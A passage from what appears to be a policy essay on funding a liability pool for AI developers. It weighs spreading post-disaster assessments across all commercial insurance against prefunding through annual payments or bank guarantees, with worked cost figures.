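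The government could spread the assessment much more widely, for instance over all commercial insurance, as the terrorism program does. It would then almost certainly get its money back, but a bakery that had never used AI would pay for an AI company's mistake. Developers would also have less reason to watch one another.

Collecting the money beforehand avoids this choice, but it is slow. Five developers paying $200 million a year each would need 20 years to save $20 billion, ignoring interest and claims. It would be quicker to require each developer to get a bank guarantee for its $4 billion share before joining. At 1% a year, the guarantee would cost each developer $40 million annually, and the bank would have to pay even if the developer went bankrupt. A bank would probably charge a financially weak start-up far more, or refuse, so the pool would learn before a disaster which developers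 couldn't pay.
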